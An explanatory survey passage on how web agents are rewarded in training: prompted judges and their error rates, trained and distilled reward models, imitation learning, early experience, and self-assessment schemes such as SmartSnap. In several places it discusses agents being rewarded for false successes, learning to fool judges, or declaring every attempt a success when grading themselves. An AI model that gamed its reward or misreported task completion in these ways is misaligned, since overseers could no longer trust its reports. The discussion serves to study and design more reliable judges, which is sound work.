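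This design takes far more computation than asking a model for a single verdict. A typical trajectory with 47 screenshots and three criteria needed 65 model calls. At that rate, the 43,200 verdicts in an OpenWebRL run would take about 2.8 million calls. OpenWebRL's attempts are shorter, so the real number would be lower, but probably still over a million. A smaller model can do some of the work, and most of the calls can run at the same time. Even so, the design looks more practical for testing an agent or filtering demonstrations than for scoring every attempt in a long training run. Rosset and colleagues measured how well its verdicts agree with people's, but did not train an agent on them.

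A prompted judge of this kind still requires skilled labour to build. The verifier contains about 2,000 lines of instructions and 3,000 lines of code, which the first author refined through 32 experiments over three weeks. A coding agent that started with the same principles but no instructions reached about 70% of the expert's level of agreement in roughly a day. WebArena's developers also needed skilled people to write their checks, but each check covered one kind of task, whereas the verifier's instructions apply to any request.

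### How often the verifier errs

Rosset and colleagues compared the three judges on two sets of attempts by Fara-7B, a small web agent. Their own annotators labelled the 140 attempts in the first set, and annotators managed by the browser company Browserbase labelled the 106 in the second. The table gives the share of failed attempts that each judge accepted and the share of successful attempts that it rejected.

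| Judge | Underlying model | Failures accepted, first set | Successes rejected, first set | Failures accepted, second set | Successes rejected, second set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager's judge | GPT-4o | 45% | 24% | 60% | 12% |
| WebVoyager's judge | GPT-5.2 | 10% | 44% | 28% | 18% |
| WebJudge | o4-mini | 22% | 33% | 40% | 12% |
| WebJudge | GPT-5.2 | 7% | 57% | 26% | 29% |
| Universal Verifier | GPT-5.2 | 1% | 32% | 8% | 31% |

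The Universal Verifier accepted very few failures, but it rejected about a third of the successes. If an agent succeeds in 20 of 100 attempts, as before, then at the error rates from the first set, 94% of the attempts the Universal Verifier accepted would be real successes, compared with 43% for WebJudge on o4-mini. At the rates from the second set, the figures would be 68% and 35%. An agent trained on the verdicts of WebJudge on o4-mini would therefore receive most of its rewards for failures.

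The rival judges became much stricter when Rosset and colleagues ran them on GPT-5.2 too, accepting fewer failures but rejecting more successes. On the first set, WebJudge rejected more than half of the successes. Rosset and colleagues conclude that their verifier's advantage comes from its design, not the model. The comparison does support the design, since neither rival matched the verifier's low false positive rate even with the same model.

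But the model matters more than this conclusion suggests. With GPT-4o writing and scoring the rubric, the Universal Verifier accepted 36% of the failures in the first set, compared with 45% for WebVoyager's judge on the same model. With o4-mini it accepted 15%, compared with 22% for WebJudge. The design helped in both cases, but it brought false positives close to zero only when combined with a stronger model. A developer who ran the same instructions on a cheaper model would get a noticeably worse judge.

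There are also reasons to doubt the exact error rates. The first author used the first set to measure progress while refining the verifier, so the 1% rate on that set partly reflects tuning to those examples. The second set wasn't used this way, but after labelling the attempts on their own, its annotators saw the Universal Verifier's verdict and reasoning and could change their labels. The table uses these later labels. Against the original labels, the verifier still accepted only 5% of failures, but it rejected 62% of successes.

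It is hard to say which labels are better. Annotators changed 34 outcome judgments, 31 of them from success to failure, and some of the corrections were clearly right. In one task, the agent had to find the cheapest certified used Porsche 911 that met several conditions. It applied the right filters, and an annotator at first marked it a success, but the results on the screen included a cheaper car. Other annotators may have just deferred to a detailed explanation. The later labels also put the rival judges at a disadvantage, because no annotator read those judges' reasoning before deciding.

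The same issue affects the claim that the verifier agrees with people as well as people agree with each other. Rosset and colleagues measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. On the original labels, the verifier's agreement with people was 0.39, and the annotators' agreement with each other was 0.57. On the labels people gave after seeing the verifier's reasoning, the figures were 0.58 and 0.53, so the claim holds only for these later labels. The low false positive rate is better supported because it holds under both sets of labels.

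These results also mean that the 74.1% OpenWebRL's agent scored on WebVoyager is probably too high. The benchmark's own judge, which gave that score, had passed 74.6% of Fara-7B's attempts on the same benchmark, while the Universal Verifier passed only 37.9%. Fara-7B's true rate probably lies in between, given how many successes the verifier rejects. OpenWebRL's gain of 14 points from reinforcement learning is harder to dismiss, because the same judge scored the agent before and after training. The gain would be misleading only if the agent had learned to produce attempts that judges in general would pass even when they fail.

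### Inspecting the site before deciding

All the judges described so far depend on evidence that the agent happened to collect. If the agent never opened the shopping cart, no screenshot shows what was in it. In an example from Rosset and colleagues, an agent was asked for the highest-ranked hockey team in the NHL's Western Conference. It looked only at the Central Division and not at the Pacific, the conference's other division. Its answer may be right, but the screenshots can't confirm it, and the Universal Verifier counts the omission as a failure.

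VeriCUA, a verifier from October 2026, instead inspects the environment before it decides. Such a judge could open the Pacific Division's table to settle the question, or look in the cart for an unwanted warranty. Like a programmatic check, this prompted judge can examine the result directly, but it doesn't need a programmer to decide in advance where to look.

VeriCUA can also abstain when it can't reach a verdict. Most of the judges above have to answer yes or no, and OpenWebRL counts an unreadable verdict as a failure. An abstention would let the trainer leave the attempt out, as Kar and colleagues do with website failures. Leaving it out is better than training the agent on a guess. But a judge might abstain mainly on long or unusual tasks, and the agent would then get little practice on the tasks that are hardest for it.

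Inspection is much easier on a site the developer owns, where the judge can query the database and the site stays as the agent left it until someone resets it. To confirm a booking on an airline's live site, the judge would probably have to log in to the user's account, which would expose private information and let the judge change or cancel the booking. Extra visits may also trigger the site's defences against automated traffic.

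A judge can also be misled by changes that happen after the agent acts. A fare that was the cheapest when the agent booked it may not be the cheapest ten minutes later, so a judge that repeats the search could reject a correct booking, or accept a wrong one because the better fare has sold out. For facts that change this quickly, the agent's screenshots may be the only evidence of what was available at the time, and a judge without such evidence has good reason to abstain.

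## The view that the agent needs a reward model trained for web tasks

Prompted judges that need little compute accept many failed attempts, while the most careful one needs dozens of model calls for each verdict. Supporters of a trained reward model expect a small model to judge web tasks accurately and with little compute once it has learned from enough labelled attempts. This approach depends heavily on where the labels come from.

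### Learning the objective from people

The method is older than web agents based on language models. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used it to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do a backflip, for which it is hard to write a reward by hand. People watched pairs of clips lasting a second or two and chose the one that looked more like a backflip. A neural network learned to give each clip a score, r, that predicted their choices by the formula

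P(a person prefers A to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))).

If clip A scores one point more than clip B, the network predicts that people will prefer A 73% of the time. The robot trained to raise its score while people kept comparing new clips. It learned the backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour to make.

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) turned this into a general proposal for making agents do what their users intend. A developer would first learn the objective from people and then train the agent to optimise it. Users often can't write down what they want as a rule because their idea of it is only implicit, but they may still recognise a good result.

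The proposal assumes that a model can learn people's intentions accurately enough and that judging a result is easier than producing it. The second assumption holds for many web tasks. For example, someone who would need an hour to compare hotels can check a suggested one in a few minutes. The assumption is less likely to hold for a request to find the cheapest flight, because confirming that no cheaper one existed may mean repeating the search.

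A reward model is attractive for tasks that no rule can score because people would label some attempts and the model would extend their judgment to the rest. But a web attempt takes much longer to judge than a clip of a robot. At the pace of Sun and colleagues' annotators, 100,000 labels would take about 78,500 hours. Developers of reward models for web agents have therefore taken most of their labels from programs or other models.

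### WebRL: extending written checks to new tasks

In *WebRL*, Qi, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained a language model with 8 billion parameters to predict labels produced by programmatic checks. They started with the training tasks in WebArena-Lite, which come with such checks. They reworded the tasks, swapped the names of places and products, and adjusted the checks to match. Several agents then attempted the tasks, and the checks labelled each attempt.

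This reward model takes as input the request, the list of the agent's actions and the text of the final page. It answers "yes" or "no", and the reward is 1 if "yes" is more probable and 0 if "no" is. The input omits earlier pages because web pages are long and the model can process only a limited amount of text at once. The model therefore can't check what those pages showed, a limitation it shares with a judge that sees only the last screenshots.

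Qi and colleagues needed a reward model, although they already had checks, because their training procedure invents tasks as it goes along. It runs in phases:

1. A language model writes new tasks based on the ones the agent has failed. One early task asked for the order quantity from a best-sellers report "for the year". A later version asked more clearly for a report with a yearly interval.
2. The agent attempts the new tasks. Nobody has written checks for them, so the reward model supplies the reward.
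3. Training updates the agent on these attempts and on stored successes from earlier phases, while limiting how far its behaviour can move in one phase. A second model, called a critic, learns to estimate the agent's prospects at each step, so that training can give different steps different credit.

In 2024, Llama-3.1-8B completed 4.8% of the WebArena-Lite test tasks before training, 20.6% after imitating demonstrations and 42.4% after WebRL. GPT-4-Turbo, then one of the strongest general models, completed 17.6%. Programmatic checks scored the test, so the result doesn't depend on the reward model's own outputs. Wei and colleagues, using their own set-up, measured 8.5% for the untrained Llama model.

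Qi and colleagues also compared the reward model with three prompted judges based on GPT-4 models. On attempts at the test tasks, the reward model's verdicts matched the programmatic checks 80.8% of the time, against 71% to 73% for the others. That comparison favours the reward model because it was trained to predict such checks. On 100 attempts labelled by people, it still led, scoring 79.4% against 73.3% for the best prompted judge, but the difference amounts to about six attempts.

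It is uncertain how much this extra accuracy helped the agent. Qi and colleagues found that performance fell when they removed the stored successes, the limit on changes in behaviour or the invented tasks, but none of these experiments replaced the reward model with a prompted judge. Wei and colleagues later did slightly better with the same Llama model and no reward model. WebRL does show that a reward model trained on tasks with checks can give useful rewards on related tasks that have none. But its new tasks used the same few websites, and moving to the open web would be a much larger step.

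### Rewarding each step

An agent learns little from an outcome reward when it rarely succeeds. In OpenWebRL, for example, the agent learns nothing from a task if all five attempts fail. The untrained Llama model succeeds 4.8% of the time on average. If that rate were the same for every task, all five attempts would fail 78% of the time. At 20.6%, the model's average after imitation learning, the figure would be 32%. The real figures are probably higher because successes tend to cluster on the easier tasks.

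A process reward could distinguish an attempt that found the right product but failed at the checkout from one that never left the home page. In *Web-Shepherd*, Kim, Chae and colleagues (2025) built what they describe as the first process reward model for web navigation.

They also wanted a reward model for use after training. A language model can write eight solutions to a mathematics problem and let a judge choose the best, but a web agent can't undo some actions, such as buying a non-refundable plane ticket. The judge therefore has to compare possible actions before the agent carries one out.

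Kim and colleagues made their training data as follows:

1. People wrote requests for real websites and demonstrated how to carry them out. The annotators had three hours of training, and ten reviewers checked the results.
2. GPT-4o turned each request and demonstration into a checklist, usually of three to five intermediate goals. The goals are deliberately broad. Setting two separate filters, for example, counts as a single goal called "filtering", so that the order of the clicks doesn't matter.
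3. At each step of a demonstration, other models proposed five actions. Those that differed from the person's action became examples of bad choices, after a set of rules had removed some that were probably valid alternatives.

The result was about 40,000 pairs of better and worse actions. The labels are reliable only if the actions the demonstrator didn't take are in fact worse, which isn't always true. Someone searching for a camera, for example, can click the search box first or type into it directly, and both are fine. The rules catch some of these cases, but a good but unusual action may still be labeled as worse.

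Web-Shepherd learned from this data to write a checklist for a new request and then assess proposed actions against it. It writes a short explanation and marks each item "yes", "in progress" or "no". The reward for an action is the average over the checklist of

P("yes") + 0.5 × P("in progress"),

where P is the probability that the model gives to each mark. In an invented example with four items, one certainly done, one certainly in progress and two not started, the reward is (1 + 0.5 + 0 + 0) / 4 = 0.375. Kim and colleagues also trained a version with the preference formula from 2017. It made poor use of the checklist and did worse, especially on WebArena's sites, which were not in the training data.

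### What step scores add, and what they cost

In one test, a judge had to rank the demonstrator's action above four alternatives at every step of a task. The 8-billion-parameter version of Web-Shepherd did so on 85% of the WebArena tasks, compared with 15% for GPT-4o with a checklist. The test is strict because one different choice fails the whole task, and it favours a model trained to prefer what demonstrators do. The WebArena percentages are all multiples of five, so the set may have included only 20 tasks.

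A more useful test measured whether the scores helped an agent complete tasks on WebArena-Lite. GPT-4o-mini proposed five actions at each step, and the agent carried out the one with the highest score. Programmatic checks determined whether the agent succeeded.

| Judge choosing the actions | Success, GPT-4o-mini as agent | Success, GPT-4o as agent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.6% | 31.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini with a checklist | 24.2% | 26.7% |
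| Web-Shepherd, 8 billion parameters | 34.5% | 39.4% |

With Web-Shepherd, the weaker agent completed 57 of the 165 tasks instead of 39. The prompted judge hardly helped that agent and made the stronger one worse. But GPT-4o's success rate on GitLab fell from 56% to 47% when Web-Shepherd chose its actions.

Kim and colleagues estimate that Web-Shepherd costs about a tenth as much to run as GPT-4o-mini and a hundredth as much as GPT-4o. This saving matters more for step-level judging than for outcome judging, because choosing among five actions at each of nine steps takes 45 assessments, while judging the outcome takes one. The estimates do not include the cost of the human demonstrations.

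Some of Web-Shepherd's errors would matter in training. It sometimes gave a low score to a scroll that would have brought the needed information into view, and an agent trained on that score would learn not to scroll. Web-Shepherd also wrote checklists that included filtering on sites with no filters, so an agent could lose points even if it did everything right.

Kim and colleagues left reinforcement learning with these step scores to future work. Their results show that the scores help an agent choose its next action, but not that they help it learn. Wan and colleagues trained agents with step scores from their reward model, SeekJudge, and these agents outperformed those trained with rule-based rewards. But the two rewards also differ in who judges the outcome, so the comparison doesn't show how much the step scores helped.

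Some systems still use step-level methods. According to the overview by Yang and colleagues, WebSTAR uses a prompted judge to filter recorded demonstrations step by step, and GUI-Libra gives rule-based rewards for individual steps. The overview lists no practice environment for either. A direct test of step rewards would be to train the same agent twice on the same tasks, once with only a final reward and once with step rewards from the same judge.

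There are other ways to deal with rare success. WebRL generates easier or clearer versions of failed tasks. Yang and colleagues began with imitation, which made a large difference on the hard tasks of Online-Mind2Web, where success was rarest. Reinforcement learning added 22.3 points there to an agent that had first imitated 412 successful attempts, but only 2.3 points to one that hadn't. Both agents learned from a final reward alone. Wei and colleagues also found the imitation stage important. A developer who can collect a few hundred good demonstrations may therefore not need step rewards to get training started, though step rewards could still speed it up.

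### A small judge trained to copy a large one

The smaller judge in OpenWebRL has 8 billion parameters. Yang and colleagues used GPT-4.1's verdicts on 12,500 attempts to train it to produce both a verdict and an explanation. They used distillation, in which a small "student" model learns to imitate a larger "teacher". At the price of GPT-4.1's verdicts in a normal run, 12,500 labels would cost about $160. Using the student saves about $545 in fees per run, so the labels pay for themselves in the first run, not counting the computing needed to train and operate the student.

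The student agreed with GPT-4.1 on 89.8% of 500 attempts kept out of its training, more often than GPT-4o or the two other judges did. Yang and colleagues then trained one agent with the student as judge and another with GPT-4.1. Their average success rates across three sets of live tasks were almost the same, but their results differed on the individual sets.

| Judge used in training | WebVoyager (595 tasks) | Online-Mind2Web (300 tasks) | DeepShop (150 tasks) | Average |
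|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 74.1% | 67.0% | 64.0% | 68.4% |
| Distilled judge | 68.9% | 67.3% | 68.7% | 68.3% |

The average weights the three sets equally, although WebVoyager has four times as many tasks as DeepShop. If every task counts equally, the agent trained with GPT-4.1 leads 70.6% to 68.4%. It leads by about 31 tasks on WebVoyager, while the agent trained with the distilled judge leads by only seven on DeepShop, which could easily be chance. The distilled judge did nearly as well as its teacher, but the matching averages make the two look closer than they were. Model judges also scored all of these tests.

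The comparison with Qwen3-VL-8B, the general-purpose judge of the same size, is more persuasive. Under that judge, reward rose but test success fell, while both rose under the distilled judge. So at this size, a judge had to be trained for web tasks before an agent could learn from it.

### Why agreement with a teacher is not agreement with people

The 89.8% figure measures how well the student copied GPT-4.1, whether GPT-4.1 was right or wrong. If GPT-4.1 accepts every attempt that ends with a confident summary, a student that learns to do the same will score perfectly on those attempts.

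The student's agreement with people could be well above or below its agreement with its teacher, GPT-4.1. If GPT-4.1 agreed with people 88% of the time, as Kar and colleagues found for GPT-4o in their own system, people would differ from the teacher on 12% of attempts. The student differs from the teacher on 10.2%. If almost all of the student's differences corrected the teacher's mistakes, the student would agree with people about 98% of the time. If they were all new mistakes, the figure would be 78%. If the student's and people's disagreements with the teacher were unrelated, it would be 80%.

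Yang and colleagues tested the student more directly on AgentRewardBench, where experts supplied the labels. Its precision was 72.8% and its recall 72.5%. An ordinary prompted judge using GPT-4o had lower precision (68.1%) but higher recall (80.3%), and its F1 score, which combines the two, was slightly higher (73.7% to 72.7%). Yang and colleagues nevertheless write that the student had the best F1 and recall. They regard its result as a lower bound because the attempts came from agents with different actions and lacked the step-by-step browser feedback the student relies on. That is a fair point, but a developer who uses the student to judge a different agent will face the same difficulty.

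Distillation had made the student a good substitute for GPT-4.1 as a judge, and it predicted GPT-4.1's verdicts clearly better than GPT-4o did. But it was no better than GPT-4o overall at predicting experts' verdicts.

### Training against false successes

Sun and colleagues tried to avoid depending on a single teacher. They also tried to avoid accepting false successes. This error is especially harmful because it rewards the agent for claiming to have finished a task it failed.

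Sun and colleagues' two reward models, OS-Shepherd-9B and OS-Shepherd-35B, judge agents on phones and desktop computers as well as the web. For training data, they collected about 320,000 verdicts from strong general-purpose models, 37% of them on web tasks. Each attempt went to several judges, with varying numbers of screenshots, and stayed in the data only if the judges were nearly unanimous, as they were for about 85% of attempts. They deliberately collected many genuine failures for the final set, which has 96,600 examples, each with a judge's written reasoning.

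Sun and colleagues first trained two general-purpose Qwen models to imitate the reasoning and verdicts. They then looked for false successes that a model could judge correctly given several tries, and used reinforcement learning to make the correct verdict more likely. Web agents are trained the same way, except that here each attempt is a verdict and the reward depends on the label.

Sun and colleagues tested the models on their 1,019 human-labelled trajectories, including 284 especially hard ones. None of the 1,019 was in the training data.

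| Judge | Accuracy, all | Failures accepted, all | Successes rejected, all | Failures accepted, hard | Successes rejected, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, before training | 76.7% | 40.1% | 1.1% | 85.9% | 2.3% |
| OS-Shepherd-9B | 86.1% | 14.0% | 13.4% | 42.4% | 33.7% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, before training | 82.2% | 25.5% | 7.6% | 63.1% | 16.3% |
| OS-Shepherd-35B | 85.6% | 13.8% | 15.0% | 39.9% | 31.4% |
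| GPT-5-mini, prompted | 86.1% | 19.8% | 6.2% | 53.5% | 20.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, prompted | 89.7% | 11.1% | 8.9% | 30.3% | 30.2% |

Training cut the share of failures that the smaller model accepted from 40% to 14%, but it also made the model reject far more successes. This is probably a good tradeoff for a reward model. After training, the larger model did little better than the smaller one.

The training also helped on tasks that other researchers had designed. On attempts from WebArena, the untrained 9-billion-parameter model agreed with the programmatic checks less often than a judge that rejected every attempt would have. After training, it agreed with them about as often as the best commercial models did.

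The method for choosing labels fails when all the strong judges accept the same false success, because the filter then keeps the attempt with the wrong label. Sun and colleagues found that judges tend to make mistakes on the same attempts. The filter also removes the attempts on which judges disagree, which are the ones a reward model could learn the most from. This may help explain why both trained models are well behind Claude Opus 4.8 on the hard attempts, with accuracies of 60.2% and 62.7% against 69.7%.

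### What a developer gains by training a judge

The accuracy argument for a trained reward model has weakened as general-purpose models have improved. In 2024, WebRL's reward model beat judges based on GPT-4 by six to nine points. In 2026, the two OS-Shepherd models were about four points behind the best prompted judge over all attempts, and seven to ten points behind on the hard ones. The tests differ, but in each of them the trained and prompted judges assessed the same attempts. The OS-Shepherd models are small and were trained on labels from large models, so it isn't surprising that they are less accurate than those models.

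Training does make a small model much better, and this matters most for price. Sun and colleagues estimate that the 51,200 verdicts needed for a modest training run would cost about $4,000 with Claude Opus 4.8, $2,300 with GPT-5.5 and $68 with OS-Shepherd-9B. That difference may determine whether a university group can afford the run.

The saving is much smaller if the alternative is a cheap commercial model. OS-Shepherd-9B costs only about a third less than the commercial judge nearest to it in price, though it does better than that judge on the hard attempts. GPT-5-mini, another small commercial model, matches OS-Shepherd-9B's overall accuracy of 86.1% but accepts more failed attempts as successes. A developer who worries mainly about false successes therefore has a reason to prefer the trained model even when money isn't the constraint.

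An open reward model also makes experiments easier to repeat and the judge easier to inspect. A company can change or withdraw a model that it offers as a paid service, so a research group that repeats an experiment a year later may get different rewards. A group that keeps its own copy of a reward model can use the same judge again, and others can examine the model and its training data. But a fixed judge gets out of date, because new agents behave differently from those in its training data, and someone then has to collect new labels and retrain it. A developer with a prompted judge can switch to a better general-purpose model in an afternoon, although the instructions may need adjusting.

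The two approaches can also be combined. The Universal Verifier is too expensive to score every attempt in a long training run, but a developer could use it to label several thousand attempts and then train a small model on those labels, much as Yang and colleagues did with GPT-4.1. The small model might keep much of the verifier's caution at a fraction of the cost. It might also lose that caution, because the verifier's accuracy comes partly from examining many screenshots one by one, and the small model would judge each attempt in a single pass.

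## The view that no separate source of reward is needed

Every source of reward described so far takes work to build and makes mistakes, so some researchers try to train web agents without a separate one. In one version, the agent copies recorded attempts or learns from the results of its own actions, and nobody scores it. In another, the agent assesses its own work.

### Learning from recorded trajectories

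A recorded trajectory shows the agent what to do at every step, unlike a single reward at the end of a task. Imitation training gives the model the request and the page as it was at one step of the recording, and makes the recorded action more likely.

Microsoft's Fara-7B, the agent whose attempts Rosset and colleagues used to compare judges, learned entirely by imitation. *Fara-7B* (Awadallah, Lara and colleagues, 2025) describes how language models wrote tasks for real websites and two cooperating agents attempted them. The Orchestrator planned and supervised while the WebSurfer operated the browser. This produced 145,603 training trajectories at about $1 each. Fara-7B is a single small model that learned to act as the pair had. Model judges put its success rate at 73.5% on WebVoyager and 34.1% on Online-Mind2Web. Human annotators put the WebVoyager figure at 62%.

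In *MolmoWeb*, Gupta, Wolters and colleagues (2026) trained agents on 278,500 trajectories, some from people and some from software, along with millions of examples of reading screenshots and locating buttons. The 8-billion-parameter version completed 78.2% of WebVoyager tasks and 35.3% of Online-Mind2Web tasks. Yang and colleagues' smaller agent reached 67.0% on Online-Mind2Web after reinforcement learning, but it had already scored higher than MolmoWeb after imitation alone, so the reward explains only part of its lead.

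A known weakness of imitation is that errors compound. An agent that clicks the wrong link may land on a page unlike any in its training data, where it is more likely to go wrong again. Hu and colleagues note that, in the worst case, the damage grows with the square of the number of steps. In an invented example, an agent makes a mistake on 1% of the steps its demonstrations cover. Over a 50-step task, it would average half a mistake if it recovered each time, but would spend about 11 steps off course if it never recovered.

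### Choosing the examples already applies a standard

Neither Fara-7B nor MolmoWeb received a reward during training, but most of their examples had passed a test of success beforehand. Awadallah and colleagues used three prompted judges to decide which attempts to keep:

- one read the text of the attempt and judged whether the actions and final answer matched the request;
- one wrote a rubric and required at least about 80% of the points;
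- one compared the final answer with the most relevant screenshots.

The judges' combined verdicts matched human judgments 83.3% of the time, with a false positive rate of 16.7%. If half of the attempts they judged had succeeded, about 17% of those they accepted would be failures, or roughly 25,000 of Fara-7B's training trajectories, although later filtering may have removed some. Training on these failures teaches the agent to repeat a failed attempt and then stop as if it had succeeded.

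Gupta and colleagues filtered their model-generated attempts with WebVoyager's judge. When Rosset and colleagues tested that judge running on GPT-4o, it accepted roughly half of the failed attempts. The rate may differ for the attempts in MolmoWeb's data, which came from a different agent.

The similarity between selecting examples and giving rewards is more than a loose analogy. Discarding the rejected attempts and imitating the others means minimising

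loss = −Σ R × log P(attempt),

where R is 1 for an attempt the judge accepted and 0 for one it rejected, and P(attempt) is the probability that the agent would produce those actions. The verdict enters the calculation where a reward would. When the attempts come from the agent itself, as in WebGym, this is one of the simplest forms of reinforcement learning. Fara-7B copied other agents instead, but a judge's verdicts still determined which behaviour became more likely.

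The same holds for agents that go on to reinforcement learning. Two such agents learned from a judge's standard before they received their first reward. Kar and colleagues started with 51,700 trajectories that their model judge had accepted, and later used the same kind of judge to supply the reward. Yang and colleagues also started with attempts that a judge had accepted, but kept only the shortest one for each task, which added a preference for short routes.

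Imitation also does not necessarily need fewer verdicts than reinforcement learning. The accepted attempts in Fara-7B's training set alone number more than three times the verdicts that a typical OpenWebRL run needs, and the judges also had to examine the attempts they rejected. However, a developer has to collect these verdicts only once and can reuse the data for other agents.

Human demonstrations can replace a model's standard of success with a person's. Gupta and colleagues' crowdworkers ticked off each part of a task as they completed it, and another person reviewed every recording. If a recording failed the review, someone corrected it or collected a new one. The demonstrations therefore still depended on a judgment about what counted as completing the task.

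For about 2% of MolmoWeb's training mixture, the task was written after the route was recorded, so there was no need to select successful attempts. A program follows a planned series of links through a website and checks the addresses it reaches. If it can't reach the next page, the recording ends at the last page it did reach. A language model then writes a request that the recorded route would satisfy. Because the request describes what already happened, an attempt can't fail by falling short of a task set beforehand. This works for learning to find pages, but it can't show an agent how to meet a demand fixed in advance, such as finding the cheapest flight.

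An agent can also learn standards of conduct from the examples. The attempts used to train Fara-7B stop before a purchase or any other step that needs the user's permission, so the agent learned to stop there too. Awadallah and colleagues acknowledge that they have no examples of what to do after that point, and that the agent may not behave as expected if it continues.

Supporters of imitation can reply that selecting examples still differs importantly from giving rewards. An imitation agent copies the false successes already in its data, but it gains nothing by discovering new ways to fool the judge. This is a good reason to prefer imitation when the only available judge is unreliable, but it doesn't show that the agent has learned without anyone defining success.

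### Learning from the consequences of actions

Demonstrations usually show only what happens after the right action. In *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), the agent also proposes several other actions at each step of a demonstration and carries them out. The training procedure records the page or message that follows each action, without scoring it.

Zhang and colleagues use these records in two ways. In one, called implicit world modelling, the agent learns to predict the result of an action, such as the error message that follows an invalid date on a flight-booking form. It then imitates the demonstrations as usual. The same model learns to predict and to act, so the agent doesn't need a separate simulator of the website.

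In self-reflection, the agent compares the result of the demonstrated action with the results of alternative actions and explains in writing why the demonstrated action is better. Suppose a user has a budget of $20 and the demonstrator clicks a $15 shirt. The agent tries a $30 shirt, sees the price and explains that it exceeds the budget. Training then teaches the agent to produce both the explanation and the demonstrated action.

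Seeing the results of alternative actions seems to matter. In one comparison on WebShop, a simulated online shop, an agent that learned from explanations written without trying the alternatives completed 25.0% of tasks, compared with 47.3% for plain imitation and 58.2% for self-reflection.

The gains were large on WebShop but small on WebArena-Lite. On WebArena-Lite, the three models tested had success rates of 4.2% to 6.1% after imitation alone and 6.1% to 8.5% with the new methods, a gain of two to six tasks out of 165. Wei and colleagues reached 44.8% by training one of the same models with rewards from WebArena's rules, but their agent was also much stronger after imitation alone, so the two set-ups differ in more than the reward.

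Zhang and colleagues then added reinforcement learning on WebShop, but not on WebArena. The table gives success on WebShop before and after this stage.

| Earlier training | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen-2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0% → 3.9% | 0.8% → 64.8% | 0.0% → 0.8% |
| Imitation | 41.8% → 82.0% | 51.6% → 84.4% | 47.3% → 80.5% |
| World modelling, then imitation | 60.2% → 92.2% | 56.2% → 91.4% | 58.6% → 91.4% |
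| Self-reflection | 52.7% → 89.8% | 62.2% → 89.8% | 58.2% → 89.8% |

Early experience gave each agent a better starting point than imitation did, and a lead of 5 to 11 points remained after reinforcement learning. But training with the reward added 28 to 40 points to every agent that had any earlier training. Agents trained by plain imitation and then with a reward also outperformed agents trained by either new method without one. The results support using early experience to prepare an agent for reinforcement learning, which is how Zhang and colleagues present it, but not as a substitute where a good reward is available.

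Early experience relies on outside standards too. For WebArena, Zhang and colleagues took attempts by leading agents and removed the failures, which left 554 successful demonstrations. Self-reflection also assumes that the demonstrated action is better than the alternatives. They discarded the model's explanation when it favoured another action. They found that comparing many alternatives at once worked less well, partly because some would also have led to success.

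The prediction stage depends least on a standard of success, since an agent can learn what a button does without anyone deciding whether pressing it was right. But the agent can't learn from this which result the user wants. It might correctly predict that one click buys a refundable ticket and another a non-refundable one, and still need a demonstration or a reward to choose between them.

The method would also be harder to use on live websites, because the trainer can't reset the site before trying each alternative. Some alternatives would be costly there. In one WebShop example, the agent clicks "Buy Now" to see what happens.

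### Letting the agent assess itself

An agent has some advantages as a judge of its own work. It has seen every page it visited, it can still open others, and it needs no second model. The main objection is that if its own verdict determined the reward, the agent could get the maximum reward by declaring every attempt a success, and training would push it towards doing so.

A developer could prevent this by having an unchanging copy of the agent give the verdicts. Then the agent in training could no longer raise its reward just by changing how it judges. But the copy would be a prompted judge, separate from the agent, and it would probably miss many of the same errors. An agent that overlooks a wrong location in a search box may well overlook it again when checking its work.

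When Awadallah and colleagues collected data for Fara-7B, they didn't rely on the acting agent to decide whether it had finished. If the WebSurfer signaled that it was done, the Orchestrator could overrule it and make it continue. Attempts that passed this check still went to the three judges.

Their records give indirect evidence of how often such a system stops at the wrong point. On short tasks from one large collection of websites, 46% of attempts either finished or ran out of budget, and the judges accepted 43% as successes. For flights, the figures were 16% and 3%. The gap only roughly indicates false success, because it includes attempts that ran out of budget without claiming to have finished, and because the judges rejected some real successes. Task length alone doesn't explain the larger gap for flights, since tasks about finding activities took even more steps and had figures of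 28% and 25%. The results for flights suggest that checking progress at every step was a poor substitute for judging the finished attempt.

Checks during an attempt can be useful even if nobody treats them as a reward. Gupta and colleagues built a version of their data-collecting agent in which one model set short-term goals and another checked recent screenshots to see whether the agent had met them. This version completed 78.5% of WebVoyager tasks, compared with 74.4% for the simpler agent. The added planning may account for some of the gain.

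### Evidence from the agent, a verdict from someone else

Defenders of self-assessment can answer the objection about incentives by having the agent supply the evidence and a separate judge give the verdict, just as an employee submits receipts for an expense claim that somebody else approves. In *SmartSnap*, Cai, Qin and colleagues (2025) apply this division to agents that operate phone apps. They call a written self-report untrustworthy because the agent has a reason to leave out its failures.

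In SmartSnap, the agent finishes the task and then selects the steps that best prove its success. It submits the step numbers, and software retrieves the recorded action and the screen that followed for each step, so the agent can't alter the evidence. The agent can also take extra actions to create better proof, such as checking that a new icon has appeared in the toolbar after installing a browser extension. A similar agent on the web could open the shopping cart before finishing to show the judge what is in it.

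A separate model, DeepSeek-R1, reads the request, the agent's closing message and the selected evidence. It assesses each submission three times, and the agent passes if at least two assessments are favourable. Relevant evidence earns 0.2 and a completed task another 0.8, while an answer in the wrong format loses 1 point. Evidence that clearly shows a failure also counts as relevant, so an agent that honestly documents a failed attempt still receives some reward. SmartSnap therefore depends on a prompted judge for its reward, although the agent selects the evidence the judge sees.

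Cai and colleagues tested the method on AndroidLab, a set of 138 phone tasks. An agent built on Qwen3-8B completed 10.1% before training, 26.8% after imitating attempts that included evidence, and 36.2% after reinforcement learning. For Qwen2.5-7B, reinforcement learning raised success only from 30.2% to 30.4%. Another model judge scored these tests from the full trajectories, which makes it less likely that the gains came only from choosing persuasive evidence. But the main comparison has no agent trained with DeepSeek-R1 reading whole trajectories, so it is unclear how much selecting evidence helped. Cai and colleagues did not test the method on web tasks.

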